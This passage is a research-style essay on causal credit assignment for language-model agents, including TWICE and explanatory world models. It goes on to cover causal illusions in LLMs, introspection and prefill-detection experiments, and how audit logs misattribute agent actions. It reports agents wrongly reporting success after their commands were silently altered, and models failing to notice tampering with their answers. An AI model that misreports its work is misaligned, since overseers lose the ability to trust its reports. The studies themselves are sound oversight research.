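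*Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) traces counterfactual reasoning in reinforcement learning to COMA, a method for teams of agents that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. COMA judges an agent's move by taking its value and subtracting the average value of the moves the agent could have made, with the teammates' moves held fixed. If a teammate was about to score anyway, the goal adds equally to both values and cancels out. The agents in Ubisoft's skating game shared their team's rewards, so a correction like this could have helped them.

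*Hindsight credit assignment* (2019) works backwards from the outcome. Suppose an agent takes a certain action on 30% of its visits to a situation. If it also took that action on 30% of the visits that ended in a reward, the reward is no evidence in the action's favour. If it took the action on 60% of those rewarded visits, the action gets some credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists newer methods that apply the same idea to agents.

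In 2021, Thomas Mesnard and colleagues added hindsight to the baseline. If an opponent stumbles late in a game, the baseline rises by the value of the stumble, and the agent's earlier move gets no credit for it. Khandoga and colleagues describe this as separating skill from luck. The adjustment is safe only if the move did not cause the stumble. Otherwise it takes away credit the agent earned, just as controlling for load wrongly clears a server agent whose own requests created the load.

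*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) points out that all of these methods train a model or a critic to approximate unobserved outcomes. A badly trained critic will assign credit incorrectly. A more direct method is available when the agent's environment can be restored.

### Going back and choosing differently

Branching produces one of the missing outcomes by running the agent again from the decision. It takes four steps:

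1. Take a finished run that scored U and return to the decision of interest.
2. Let the agent draw another action there.
3. Let it continue to the end, and call the new score U′.
4. Compute the difference, D = U − U′.

Averaged over many repetitions, D equals the advantage, but a single D can mislead. When the query succeeds 55% of the time, against 45% for a freshly drawn one, a single comparison favours the query with probability 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30% and counts against it with probability 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20%. Otherwise, the two runs tie. Even if the query made no difference and every run had an even chance of success, half of all comparisons would still show a difference.

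The two runs differ in more than the decision. After the branch, the agent samples its later queries again, may stop searching sooner and may phrase the final answer differently. D therefore combines the effect of the decision with the effect of these later random differences. Running more alternatives against the same original run does not fix this, because every comparison still includes the random variation in that original run.

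### The same luck with a different choice

In October 2026, Surio and colleagues published a remedy called Twin-World Credit Estimation (TWICE), which exposes both runs to the same random events after the decision. Simulation researchers have long used a similar technique called "common random numbers".

The method starts from how a language model picks a token. The model gives every candidate token v a score ℓ(v), and the sampler can choose as follows:

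token = the v with the largest ℓ(v)/τ + ξ(v)

The temperature τ controls how often unlikely tokens are chosen, and ξ(v) is a random number drawn separately for each candidate from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Sampling this way reproduces the model's ordinary probabilities exactly. It also puts all the randomness in the run into the numbers ξ. If the search tool and the grader always give the same response to the same input, the question, the decisions and these numbers determine the final score.

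TWICE labels each set of random numbers by its episode, turn, line within the turn and position in the line. To build a twin of a run, it draws an alternative for one turn with fresh numbers. From the next turn on, the twin reuses the original run's numbers in the same places.

The random numbers are labeled by turn and line because the alternative is often longer or shorter than the original. If both runs read from one long list, a query that was one token longer would shift every later draw, and the runs would no longer use the same random numbers at the same points. With the labels, the draws match up again at the next line.

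The average of D is still the advantage, however closely or loosely the twins track each other. What changes is the variance:

Var(D, twins) = (1 − ρ) × Var(D, independent runs)

Here ρ is the correlation between the twins' outcomes. Surio and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.57, which leaves 43% of the variance. The correlation was highest, at 0.72, for decisions that hardly mattered, because the twin tends to repeat the original run and reach the same result. Independent runs produce the most spurious credit for these same decisions.

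When outcomes are simply success or failure, twins can also reduce the number of pairs needed to tell whether a decision helped or hurt. Let Δ be the decision's effect on the success rate. Independent runs disagree by chance about half the time, and these irrelevant differences obscure the effect, so the number of pairs needed grows as 1/Δ². Suppose instead that ideal twins differ only when the decision helped. They then differ in a share Δ of pairs, and every difference has the right sign. The first difference is therefore enough, and the number of pairs needed grows only as 1/Δ. The table gives the pairs needed to get the sign right 95% of the time, assuming success rates near 50% and counting an overall tie as wrong.

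| Effect Δ | Independent runs | Ideal twins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 140 pairs | 29 pairs |
| 0.01 | about 13,600 pairs | 299 pairs |

In practice, twins sometimes differ in the opposite direction from the decision's average effect, and the proof of the faster rate requires these reversals to be no more common than the effect itself. A decision can also change the rest of the run without improving it on balance. Its twins will then differ often and in both directions, so the number of twins needed again scales as 1/Δ².

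### Does shared luck improve training?

Surio and colleagues trained search agents on questions answerable from Wikipedia and tested them on seven benchmarks. They also estimated the true advantage of each of 1,036 decisions from 128 runs. They then counted how often a method's credit had the wrong sign when the true advantage was at least 0.05 above or below zero. The table shows results for the small model Qwen2.5-3B.

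| Method | Average score | Tokens generated, relative to GRPO | Wrong-sign credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 1.0 | 31.8% |
| VinePPO (fresh runs from before and after each decision) | 40.8% | 3.2 | 18.6% |
| CRR (one independent branch per decision tested) | 40.3% | 1.7 | 21.7% |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 1.7 | 6.9% |

On a model of seven billion parameters, the average rose from 42.0% under GRPO to 46.5% under TWICE. Extra computation explains little of this gain, since doubling GRPO's runs on the smaller model added only 0.7 points. Shared luck explains only part of TWICE's lead over CRR, because TWICE also favours decisions where a twin takes little compute and is likely to end differently. When Surio and colleagues kept that rule but gave the branches independent luck, the smaller model scored 41.2%, so shared luck accounted for about 1.5 of the 2.4 points between the two methods.

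Although wrong-sign credit fell from 21.7% to 6.9%, a single pair of twins is no more likely to give the right sign than a single independent pair. If we toss a coin whenever a pair ties, either method gives the right sign with probability (1 + Δ)/2. In a small artificial task where Surio and colleagues could calculate every advantage exactly, one pair gave the right sign 56% of the time with twins and 57% with independent runs. With 16 pairs, twins gave the right sign 89% of the time and independent runs 76%.

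Much of the improvement therefore comes from ties. In training, 71% of twin pairs tied, compared with 48% of CRR's pairs. A tie adds no credit for that decision, whereas a random plus or minus one contributes to the kind of drift that entrenches idle habits. TWICE also keeps some uniform credit by adding the result of the twin comparison to GRPO's score for the whole run. Removing GRPO's score lowered accuracy by a point.

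### What has to be repeatable

TWICE needs tools that return the same result when the agent repeats a request. Search engines over fixed collections, simulators and sandboxed code all do this. Live web search does so only if the trainer stores each result and serves it again. Unstable search results weaken the match between twins. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced each retrieved passage with probability 0.3, ρ fell to 0.36, although TWICE still beat CRR by 1.7 points. A payment service with real customers is harder to handle, because the first run has already changed it.

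The twins also depend on how one assigns the random numbers. Different assignments give the same averages but can give different twins for the same run. Surio and colleagues call their answer to what would have happened "exact", which is true for their sampler and their labels. Only the averages matter for training, but the choice of assignment becomes an assumption about the case when someone wants to know whether one query made the agent miss a particular answer.

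Even returning to the decision is difficult. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) studied tokens in maths solutions where the model's top two choices had been close. It forced each choice in turn, ran several continuations from both, and assigned credit by comparing how many reached the right answer. Repeating the whole procedure from the model's stored internal state, with identical random seeds, changed whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 9–23% of the cases where any repetition had found an effect.

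Most published methods feed the text back in as a new prompt instead of restoring the stored state, and this raised the disagreement by a further 14–28 percentage points. The disagreement comes from rounding, because the order in which a chip adds numbers depends on how the software groups requests. A tiny difference can change which token is chosen when the choice is close. Most of the changes were to or from zero and showed no clear bias in either direction, so averages over many tokens are largely reliable, but lists of "critical tokens" are not. In Matteson's main test, the lists from stored state and from re-fed text had 68% of their combined tokens in common, compared with 84% for two identical replays. Software that fixes the order of addition removed every disagreement.

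### Testing the words without running on

Branching at every token of a long answer would take a great deal of compute. Several methods from 2026 instead change a piece of text, leave the rest of the answer as it is, and measure how the model's probabilities shift.

Khandoga and colleagues blank out one span of reasoning at a time, such as "23 + 45 = 68", and measure how far the probability of the final answer falls. The further it falls, the more weight the span gets in training. Testing spans takes five to ten extra passes through the model per answer, while testing single tokens would take 200 to 500. On grade-school maths, three small models scored 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points higher than with uniform credit, though only one of the three gains was statistically significant at the end of training. Training took 32–74% longer. The method brought no benefit on programming tasks, perhaps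 because a program's correctness rarely depends on one line of reasoning.

Reversing the weights made all three models worse than uniform credit did, so the scores are informative, but they don't measure what produced the answer. In one solution, the line that gave the final result, "36 − 10 + 2 = 28", got the lowest score, presumably because the model could redo the arithmetic without seeing that line. This is a well-known weakness of the but-for test, which misses a cause when a back-up would have produced the same result.

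Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, blank out one token at a time, which requires an extra pass for each token. A shortcut estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation training uses to find how each input influences a result. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average maths score from 51.3% to 53.7%, and the shortcut raised it to 53.2%.

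*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) changes the context instead. It rescores each token of a finished solution in two extra passes, one after telling the model that the solution is brilliant and correct, and one after telling it that the solution is terrible and wrong. Of the tokens that responded clearly to both verdicts, 91–96% shifted in the same direction both times. Opposite verdicts should have produced opposite shifts if the shifts reflected each token's part in the result. Scores changed most for words like "Wait" and "Therefore" and barely changed for digits and equals signs.

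He and colleagues concluded that these shifts measure sensitivity to the prompt and that sensitive tokens should get slightly less credit. With that change, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 43.6% on a 2025 competition, compared with 36.7% under GRPO. But giving the same tokens slightly more credit also beat GRPO, though by less. At most one of these changes can match what the tokens contributed, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a method has found the right causes.

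### Reading the run instead of re-running it

The same doubt applies with more force to a method that changes nothing in the run. A streaming service that recommends a podcast may wait weeks to learn whether the listener stays, and it cannot send the listener back to try another show. For such cases Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, proposed Explanatory World Models in October 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the record of a run and names the earlier events that best explain each outcome, giving each event a weight w between 0 and 1. A fixed rule then moves the reward m to those events:

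share of event c = m × w_c / (sum of the weights kept)

The rule discards weights below a threshold, then divides the reward among the remaining causes in proportion to their weights. If a reward of 4 has three proposed causes with weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.2, the first event receives 2.4, the second 1.6 and the third nothing. If one of these events has proposed causes of its own, the rule can pass its share back to them. The shares always add up to the original reward. The training algorithm may still discount for delay, but it measures the delay from the cited event instead of the end of the run.

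Corcoll and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools, and withheld all reward until the end. In one run the agent earned 4 points for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The method's first step moved the points to those three achievements. A second step passed some of them back to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had made the later achievements possible.

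The training comparison used only the method's first step. PPO, an ordinary algorithm, scored little better than random play at every episode length tested. LaRe, another method that draws on a language model, did nearly as well as Explanatory World Models in episodes of up to 150 steps. At 1,000 steps, Explanatory World Models scored about twice as high as LaRe. This is good evidence that the method helps when rewards come late.

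Corcoll and colleagues did not check whether the events named in the Crafter explanations actually caused the rewards. Rewarding an agent for gathering wood will help it in a game where wood is generally useful, even if the wood it gathered in a particular run went to waste. They came closer to such a check in WordCraft, a game about combining items, where they also ran a version that knew the true recipes. The language model's explanations led to nearly the same score, but this too compares the agents' results and not the individual explanations.

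In one of their own experiments, two incorrect rules greatly improved results. Users of a simulated video app left when a new video's tags overlapped with those of earlier ones. The language model inferred a rule against repeating any tag from the last five videos, and the researchers used it to filter recommendations. The average return rose from 3.8 to 6.7. When they extended the rule to cover the whole session, the return rose to 13.2, still below the 15.7 achieved with the app's true rule.

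The explanations also rely on what the language model already knows. In a film-recommendation test, hiding the titles and other names made the method less effective. Prior knowledge helps in a game where collecting stone requires a pickaxe, as in many other games. It helps less in an unfamiliar system, and the record alone may not be enough. Zhang proves that a text record can leave even the direction of an effect undetermined.

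A maintenance agent can illustrate the proof. Suppose it restarts a service only on nights when a hidden sensor is on, which is half of them, and the service never fails. Restarting might prevent a failure when the sensor is on and do nothing when it is off. In that case, restarting every night would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with never restarting. Or restarting might do nothing when the sensor is on and crash the service when it is off, so that restarting every night would lower the success rate by 50 points. If the record omits the sensor, both cases produce the same text, and no reader can tell them apart without outside knowledge.

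A mistaken explanation can also do more harm than credit given by chance. In the toy learner, chance credit for an idle action averaged out to zero. If a language model cites the same idle action whenever a reward follows it, the error consistently favors that action, and more training can strengthen the habit instead of averaging it away. Researchers could test for this, at least in Crafter, by restoring the game to a point before a cited event, preventing the event, and checking whether the agent still unlocks the achievement.

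## Do language models mistake coincidence for cause, even about their own actions?

A language model that explains why a run succeeded has to judge what counts as evidence of a cause. Psychologists have measured this kind of judgement in people for decades, using tasks in which the outcome is equally likely with or without the supposed cause (ΔP = 0), so the right answer is "no effect".

### Seeing an effect where there is none

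In the usual version, a participant reads the records of 20 to 100 fictitious patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a medicine and whether the patient recovered. The participant then rates the medicine from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective). Even when patients recover equally often without the medicine, people tend to rate it well above zero.

The 2015 review by Matute and colleagues reports that people rate the medicine as more effective when most patients recover, and also when most patients take it. Both conditions make coincidences common. If 80% of patients take the medicine and 80% recover whether or not they take it, 64% of the records show someone who took it and got better. If both figures are 20%, only 4% do.

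People can make the same error about their own actions, which psychologists call the illusion of control. In a 1979 experiment, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to press or not press a button and then judge how much control they had over a green light. In some versions, they had none. Students without symptoms of depression still reported considerable control when the light came on in 75% of trials, but little when it came on in 25%. Depressed students judged their control more accurately, although later experiments have not always reproduced that difference. People who want the light on also tend to press often, so more of their presses coincide with the light.

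### A thousand useless medicines

Carro and colleagues gave the medicine task to three language models. They generated 1,000 sets of patient records, all with a ΔP of zero, and assigned them to 100 pairs of treatment and illness. Some pairs were real, such as paracetamol and fever, and some came from alternative medicine. Others used invented names ("Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn") or just letters. The team told each model to imagine it was a doctor or a medical researcher, gave it the records as a single list and asked for a number from 0 to 100. Each model rated every set ten times.

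| Model | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Answers of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 11.4 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 19.7 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 23.7 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count any rating above zero as a causal illusion, which is too strict. In the one full set of records they print, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did three of the six who did not take it, so ΔP is zero. (Their summary table for the same set has different counts, also with a ΔP of zero.) With only six untreated patients, the 95% confidence interval for ΔP runs from roughly −44 to +44 percentage points. The rating scale has no negative numbers, so a model that allows for this uncertainty can only move its rating up from zero.

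The instructions also discouraged zeros. They described 50 as "quite effective" and forbade any explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, a 2026 study of how context changes models' answers, defines causal caution as admitting that the evidence is insufficient, naming the specific obstacle (such as a missing control group), and proposing a further check. A model that may reply only with a number can do none of these. Carro and colleagues concede that models may avoid the ends of a scale, and that their study had no human control group and did not let the models reason step by step.

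The order of the records may matter too. In the printed set, the first 13 patients all took the medicine and recovered. Carro and colleagues suggest that early successes like these could raise the ratings, but they did not test this.

Even so, neither caution about small samples nor medical knowledge explains an average rating of 76 without a single zero. A model has good reason to believe that paracetamol reduces fever whatever a few dozen records show, but the models rated the invented and lettered treatments at least as high as the real ones. The models also disagreed widely about identical records, so at least some of them were judging badly.

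In an earlier study from December 2024, the same group gave these models a more natural task, writing headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about spurious correlations. Writing as journalists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet implied causation in 17.5% of headlines, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28.9% and GPT-4o-Mini in 35.4%. An analysis of press releases written by people had found a rate of 22%. The press releases covered different research, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the rating scale made the models look worse than they would in ordinary writing.

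### Do newer models do better?

All three of those models are now old, but a test from October 2026 gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with 100 people per task. In one task, the people and models read about two suggestive sequences of events: a burst of emails before a promotion decision, and visits by business owners before price rises. They rated how strongly the events were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37.

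The researchers also gave four of the models versions with clearer evidence. In one version, the supposed effect came before the supposed cause, and in another, records directly confirmed the connection. The table shows three of these models.

| | Effect came first | Ambiguous | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

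The models' ratings change with the evidence and reflect the fact that a cause cannot follow its effect. But GPT-5.2 rated suggestive timing almost as highly as proof. If a monitor behaved this way and saw an edit at 14:00 followed by a failure at 14:04, it would be almost as confident that the edit caused the failure as if the error message had named the edited file.

OpenAI's later models did not do better on this task. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.44, GPT-5 5.54 and GPT-5.2 6.24. Asking the models to reason step by step helped, but their average stayed about 11% above the human average. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, and its successors may behave differently.

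Mai and colleagues' other two tasks are weaker evidence. In one, participants read 26 statements about members of one animal community and 13 about another, then chose a teammate. In both communities, 69% of the statements described good behaviour. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time and the models only 15%, which the researchers interpret as an imagined link between the larger group and good behaviour. But someone who dislikes uncertainty has a sound reason to prefer the community with more evidence. Even without that dislike or any illusion, someone who starts with no opinion and applies Bayes' rule would pick the larger community every time, because they would expect 67.9% good behaviour from it and 66.7% from the smaller one.

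The researchers tried to rule this out by making the larger community slightly worse, with 67% good behaviour against 69% in the smaller one. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller one only 31% of the time. But caution could outweigh a difference of only two or three points.

They also looked inside three open models for the source of the high ratings. A reminder to consider uncertainty strengthened features associated with weighing evidence and alternative explanations, and weakened those associated with details of the story. When they pushed the models' internal activity in the same direction without the reminder, ratings of the ambiguous events fell by 8–25%. This is an improvement only if the models still give high ratings to connections supported by good evidence.

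*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (September 2026), a survey, describes other tests in which models found causal relations in texts that contained none. It adds that models still struggle with complicated causal structures and that few benchmarks test interventions or counterfactuals.

### A thought just before the event

Research on people gives reason to doubt that an agent can judge its own actions better than those of others, even though it has access to whatever produced them. In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had pairs of people move a pointer together around a screen full of small objects, stopping every so often. One member of each pair secretly worked for the experimenters. On some trials, this accomplice forced the pointer to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, while the real participant heard the word "swan" through headphones.

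Participants then rated how much they had intended the stop. Their ratings were higher when they heard the word one to five seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people feel they caused an event when a thought comes just before it, matches it, and is the only obvious explanation, but this feeling is an inference and can be wrong.

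Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026), in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, compare thought and action to lightning and thunder. The flash comes first, but an electrical discharge causes both, so the discharge is a confounder in the sense used in the busy server example. They cite an experiment in which magnetic pulses to the brain influenced which finger people moved, although the people still felt they had chosen freely. Their broader claim, that all experience of free will is an illusion of this kind, assumes that every decision is determined in advance, an assumption the pointer experiment doesn't require.

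### Words put into a model's answer

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which includes a close parallel to the swan experiment. The test has four steps:

1. Show the model a sentence and ask which word comes to mind.
2. Replace its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. Ask whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident.
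4. Repeat the test, but plant the concept of bread in the model's internal activity while it processes the original sentence, before the forced answer.

Lindsey found the pattern for a concept, such as bread, by recording the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracting its average activity for other words. Without the planted pattern, models usually called the word an accident, but with it, Claude Opus 4.1 could accept "bread" as its own choice and make up a reason for having thought of it.

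Lindsey tested 50 combinations of sentence and word. Planting the matching concept significantly reduced how often Opus 4.1 denied intending the word, but only when he planted it slightly past the midpoint of the network. As a control, he planted the concept only when the model reached the question about its intention. This had no similar effect, just as hearing "swan" after the pointer had stopped did little to make people feel responsible.

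So the model's answer depends partly on its internal state before the word appeared, and not only on rereading the conversation. This usefully lets the model detect many words that someone else has put into its answer. But it detects only a match between an earlier state and a later word. Lindsey supplied both, and neither caused the other, yet the model still treated the match as a sign that the word was its own.

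Lindsey calls this ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". In a companion test, he told models that he might plant a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the thought about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no planted thought, it never reported one. Lindsey used only a few prompts, and models never encounter planted concepts in training. He also found the strongest effects by searching over many depths and strengths, so they show what is possible rather than typical.

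The wording of the question also matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced ten open models to begin their answers with prewritten text. When this changed a model's behavior, the model still said it had intended the answer 25% of the time on average. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the answer, three of the models almost always said no, whether or not someone had.

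### One claim under four labels

A model also has to recognise when something it has already written is wrong. An agent that wrote "my edit caused the outage" in its reasoning may later need to withdraw the claim. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters who appears to have made a claim.

The researchers inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the tasks where the model didn't correct it unprompted. They then asked the model to check its work and point out any error. In some versions, they also repeated the statement verbatim as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. Another model judged whether the answer explicitly rejected the statement. The table shows how often answers rejected it in five of the 12 combinations of model and subject, each with 30 tasks.

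| | Own thought only | User | Tool | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label produced a significant improvement, and the best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Seeing the statement twice might explain part of this improvement, so Chen and colleagues repeated the statement under the model's own label, which added only seven points. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made the results worse.

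*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) calls this kind of test a "provenance swap". It changes the apparent source and keeps the content the same, so the difference in results shows the effect of the source label.

The label mainly affected whether the model pointed out the error. The final answers hardly changed, because models often worked out the right result without mentioning the false statement. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the models can check the statement but have not learned that they can reject their own earlier words. This is still a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's written account, because the agent can work around a false claim without correcting it in the record.

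Sometimes the claim does affect the answer. On maths problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false statement planted in its own thoughts 83% of the time, but adopted the same statement at most 3% of the time when it was labelled as coming from an outside source. The outside label offered little protection once an instruction told the model to treat its memory as true without checking, and adoption rose to 70%.

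The experiment covers only arithmetic and logic puzzles, where a claim is plainly right or wrong, and Chen and colleagues selected cases in which the models had failed. Some models trained to reason at length have less of the problem. gpt-oss-20B rejected 77% of the false statements under its own label, and in a smaller check DeepSeek-R1 rejected all of them under every label. It is an open question whether those models would as readily withdraw a mistaken claim about what they had caused.

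### Taking one's own action as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) also gives a theoretical reason to expect false attribution when a model learns by imitation, a problem it calls self-delusion. Its simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, which leave out what the expert knew.

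As a prediction about the expert, "whichever box is opened will contain the prize" is perfectly correct. Now let the model choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it continues to predict as before, it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it and becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize:

- P(prize | a) = 1
- P(prize | do(a)) = ½

The expert's knowledge is a confounder, and a choice made without that knowledge is no evidence of where the prize is. The model should therefore treat its own actions as interventions, written do(a), and use ordinary conditioning for everything it observes.

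A second example shows how the mistake can persist after repeated failure. A gambler faces five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then tries machine 3 and wins nothing.

A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary machine as on the best one, so a loss on machine 3 should cut the odds that it is the best, compared with any particular rival, to a third of what they were. But if the model also counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies those odds by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. The combined factor is 6 × ⅓ = 2, so each loss doubles the odds in favour of the machine just played.

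| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Belief that it is best, using do(a) | Belief that it is best, conditioning on a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 33% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 89% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of this game three times with each method. In one run with ordinary conditioning, the model played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. All three runs with do(a) ended mostly on machine 1. The run that stuck to machine 3 resembles the toy learner that settled on an idle action by chance, but here the habit can form without a lucky reward, because the model treats its own choice as evidence.

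A maintenance agent could make the same mistake. Suppose engineers restarted a service only when they knew it was leaking memory, and a model learned from logs that didn't record the leaks. When the model itself restarts a healthy service, the log looks like the logs from leaking services. The model may then report that the service had a leak and that the restart fixed it.

The error disappears if the model can see everything that guided the expert, and it shrinks if later observations make the hidden facts clear. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids it by treating actions as choices made outside the model of the world. For imitation learning, Ortega and colleagues describe a remedy in which the model acts and the expert then shows what the right action would have been. Recorded demonstrations alone are generally not enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after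 the model's mistakes.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) produced the error in a small game with levers. Experts knew the right position of every lever, but the model could infer only the first ten and had to guess the last five. Because the experts' settings were always right, the model should learn to expect no further attempts once the last five levers were set, even when it had set them itself. Further training on its own games reduced the error.

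Chat models receive extensive further training after they learn to predict text, and it changes how they respond to their own words. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. In models with this further training, entropy was three to four times lower on their own text than on text from elsewhere. A model trained only to predict text showed no such difference. In one family of models, the difference appeared after training on example answers, before the models had learned from any of their own answers.

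A model that can recognise its own text has the information it needs to treat its past actions as interventions, but it may not use the information that way. Growing more confident after its own text doesn't settle the question, because self-delusion would have the same effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey attribute part of the increase to a simpler cause. A model's own text is rarely surprising to it, and unsurprising text makes its next predictions more confident. They also found that when a model states whether it wrote a passage, it relies on a separate mechanism that acts just before it answers. Its answer is therefore weak evidence of how it treated the passage while working.

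## How do audit logs tie events to the wrong agent?

Investigators prefer records made outside the model because an agent can be wrong about what it caused. But no single log records every step from a model's decision to the failure of a service, so investigators have to join several logs, usually by matching times, names and accounts, and each join can go wrong.

### Four records of one edit

The coding agent's edit to the configuration file at 14:00 leaves traces in four places.

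| Layer | Entry for the edit | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model messages | A reply proposing a new database address | Whether anything ran |
| Declared tool call | The command the agent's software passed on | What the command shell received and started |
| Operating-system events | Process 4127 wrote 212 bytes to the file | Which message led to the write |
| Account identity | The account "deploy" had permission to write | Who or what was using the account |

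The agent's software usually gives a message and its tool call a common identifier, and the operating system records which account each process runs under. Linking the tool call to the operating system's events is harder because they often share no identifier, so the investigator must infer which process the command started.

Even the text of a command may change before it runs, because it passes through several programs that may each read it by different rules. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell commands that coding agents had issued for six developers on Windows. The researchers replayed the recorded commands through the same programs, with a harmless program at the end that reported what it received.

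Claude Code's Bash tool altered about 2.5% of all the shell commands and 12.0% of those that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the tool merged pairs of backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 81% of the time. The problem depends on the set-up, since on Linux none of 4,012 commands from nine developers changed when the agent's software passed them to the shell directly.

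An investigator who reads only the declared calls will therefore sometimes blame the model for a command it wrote correctly. Yang and colleagues gave a language-model judge the transcripts of 102 failed calls, chosen to include several kinds of failure. The judge blamed the model for 97 of them, although the route had caused 56. In another test, 13 models had to save their work with a message containing quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the intended message arrived in only one of 39 runs, and in 19 runs the agent wrongly reported success at the end.

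Role labels in a transcript can also cause misattribution. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, found that an entry with the role "user" may come from another agent that delegated the task. Anyone who reads that label literally will attribute an agent's request to a person. The study recommends following the session identifiers that link the two agents. These identifiers often remain on disk after the software has removed the delegated session from its index.

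### How often does an agent act just before an incident by chance?

When logs have no common identifier, investigators resort to matching events with an agent's actions by time. A match in time is weaker evidence the more often the agent acts anyway.

Suppose an agent acts at random moments, λ times a minute on average, and an unrelated incident occurs. The number of actions in the w minutes before it follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a probability of e^(−λw) that there were none. The chance of at least one is therefore:

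P(action in the window) = 1 − e^(−λw)

| Agent's average rate | 1-minute window | 5-minute window | 30-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 minutes (λ = 0.01) | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| Once in 10 minutes (λ = 0.1) | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| Once a minute (λ = 1) | 63% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

If ten independent agents each act once every ten minutes on average, together they act about once a minute, so there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them acted in the five minutes before any given incident. An investigator who looks for "the agent that acted just before" will nearly always find one.

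Bayes' rule shows how far such a match should raise suspicion. If a guilty agent always acts within the window, the match is certain when the agent is guilty and has probability 1 − e^(−λw) when it is innocent. The odds of guilt change as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × 1/(1 − e^(−λw))

Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% suspicion that an agent caused an event, or odds of 1 to 9. If the agent acts once every ten minutes, a match within five minutes multiplies those odds by 2.54 and raises the suspicion to 22%. If the agent acts once a minute, the same match multiplies the odds by only 1.007 and raises the suspicion to 10.06%.

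Assuming that a guilty agent always acts within the window makes a match stronger evidence of guilt. If only half of harmful actions take effect within five minutes, and the agent's other actions continue at the usual rate, a match raises the probability that the slow agent is guilty to 16% instead of 22%. An empty window then halves the odds of guilt for either agent. The busy agent rarely has an empty window, but when it does, that is much stronger evidence than a match.

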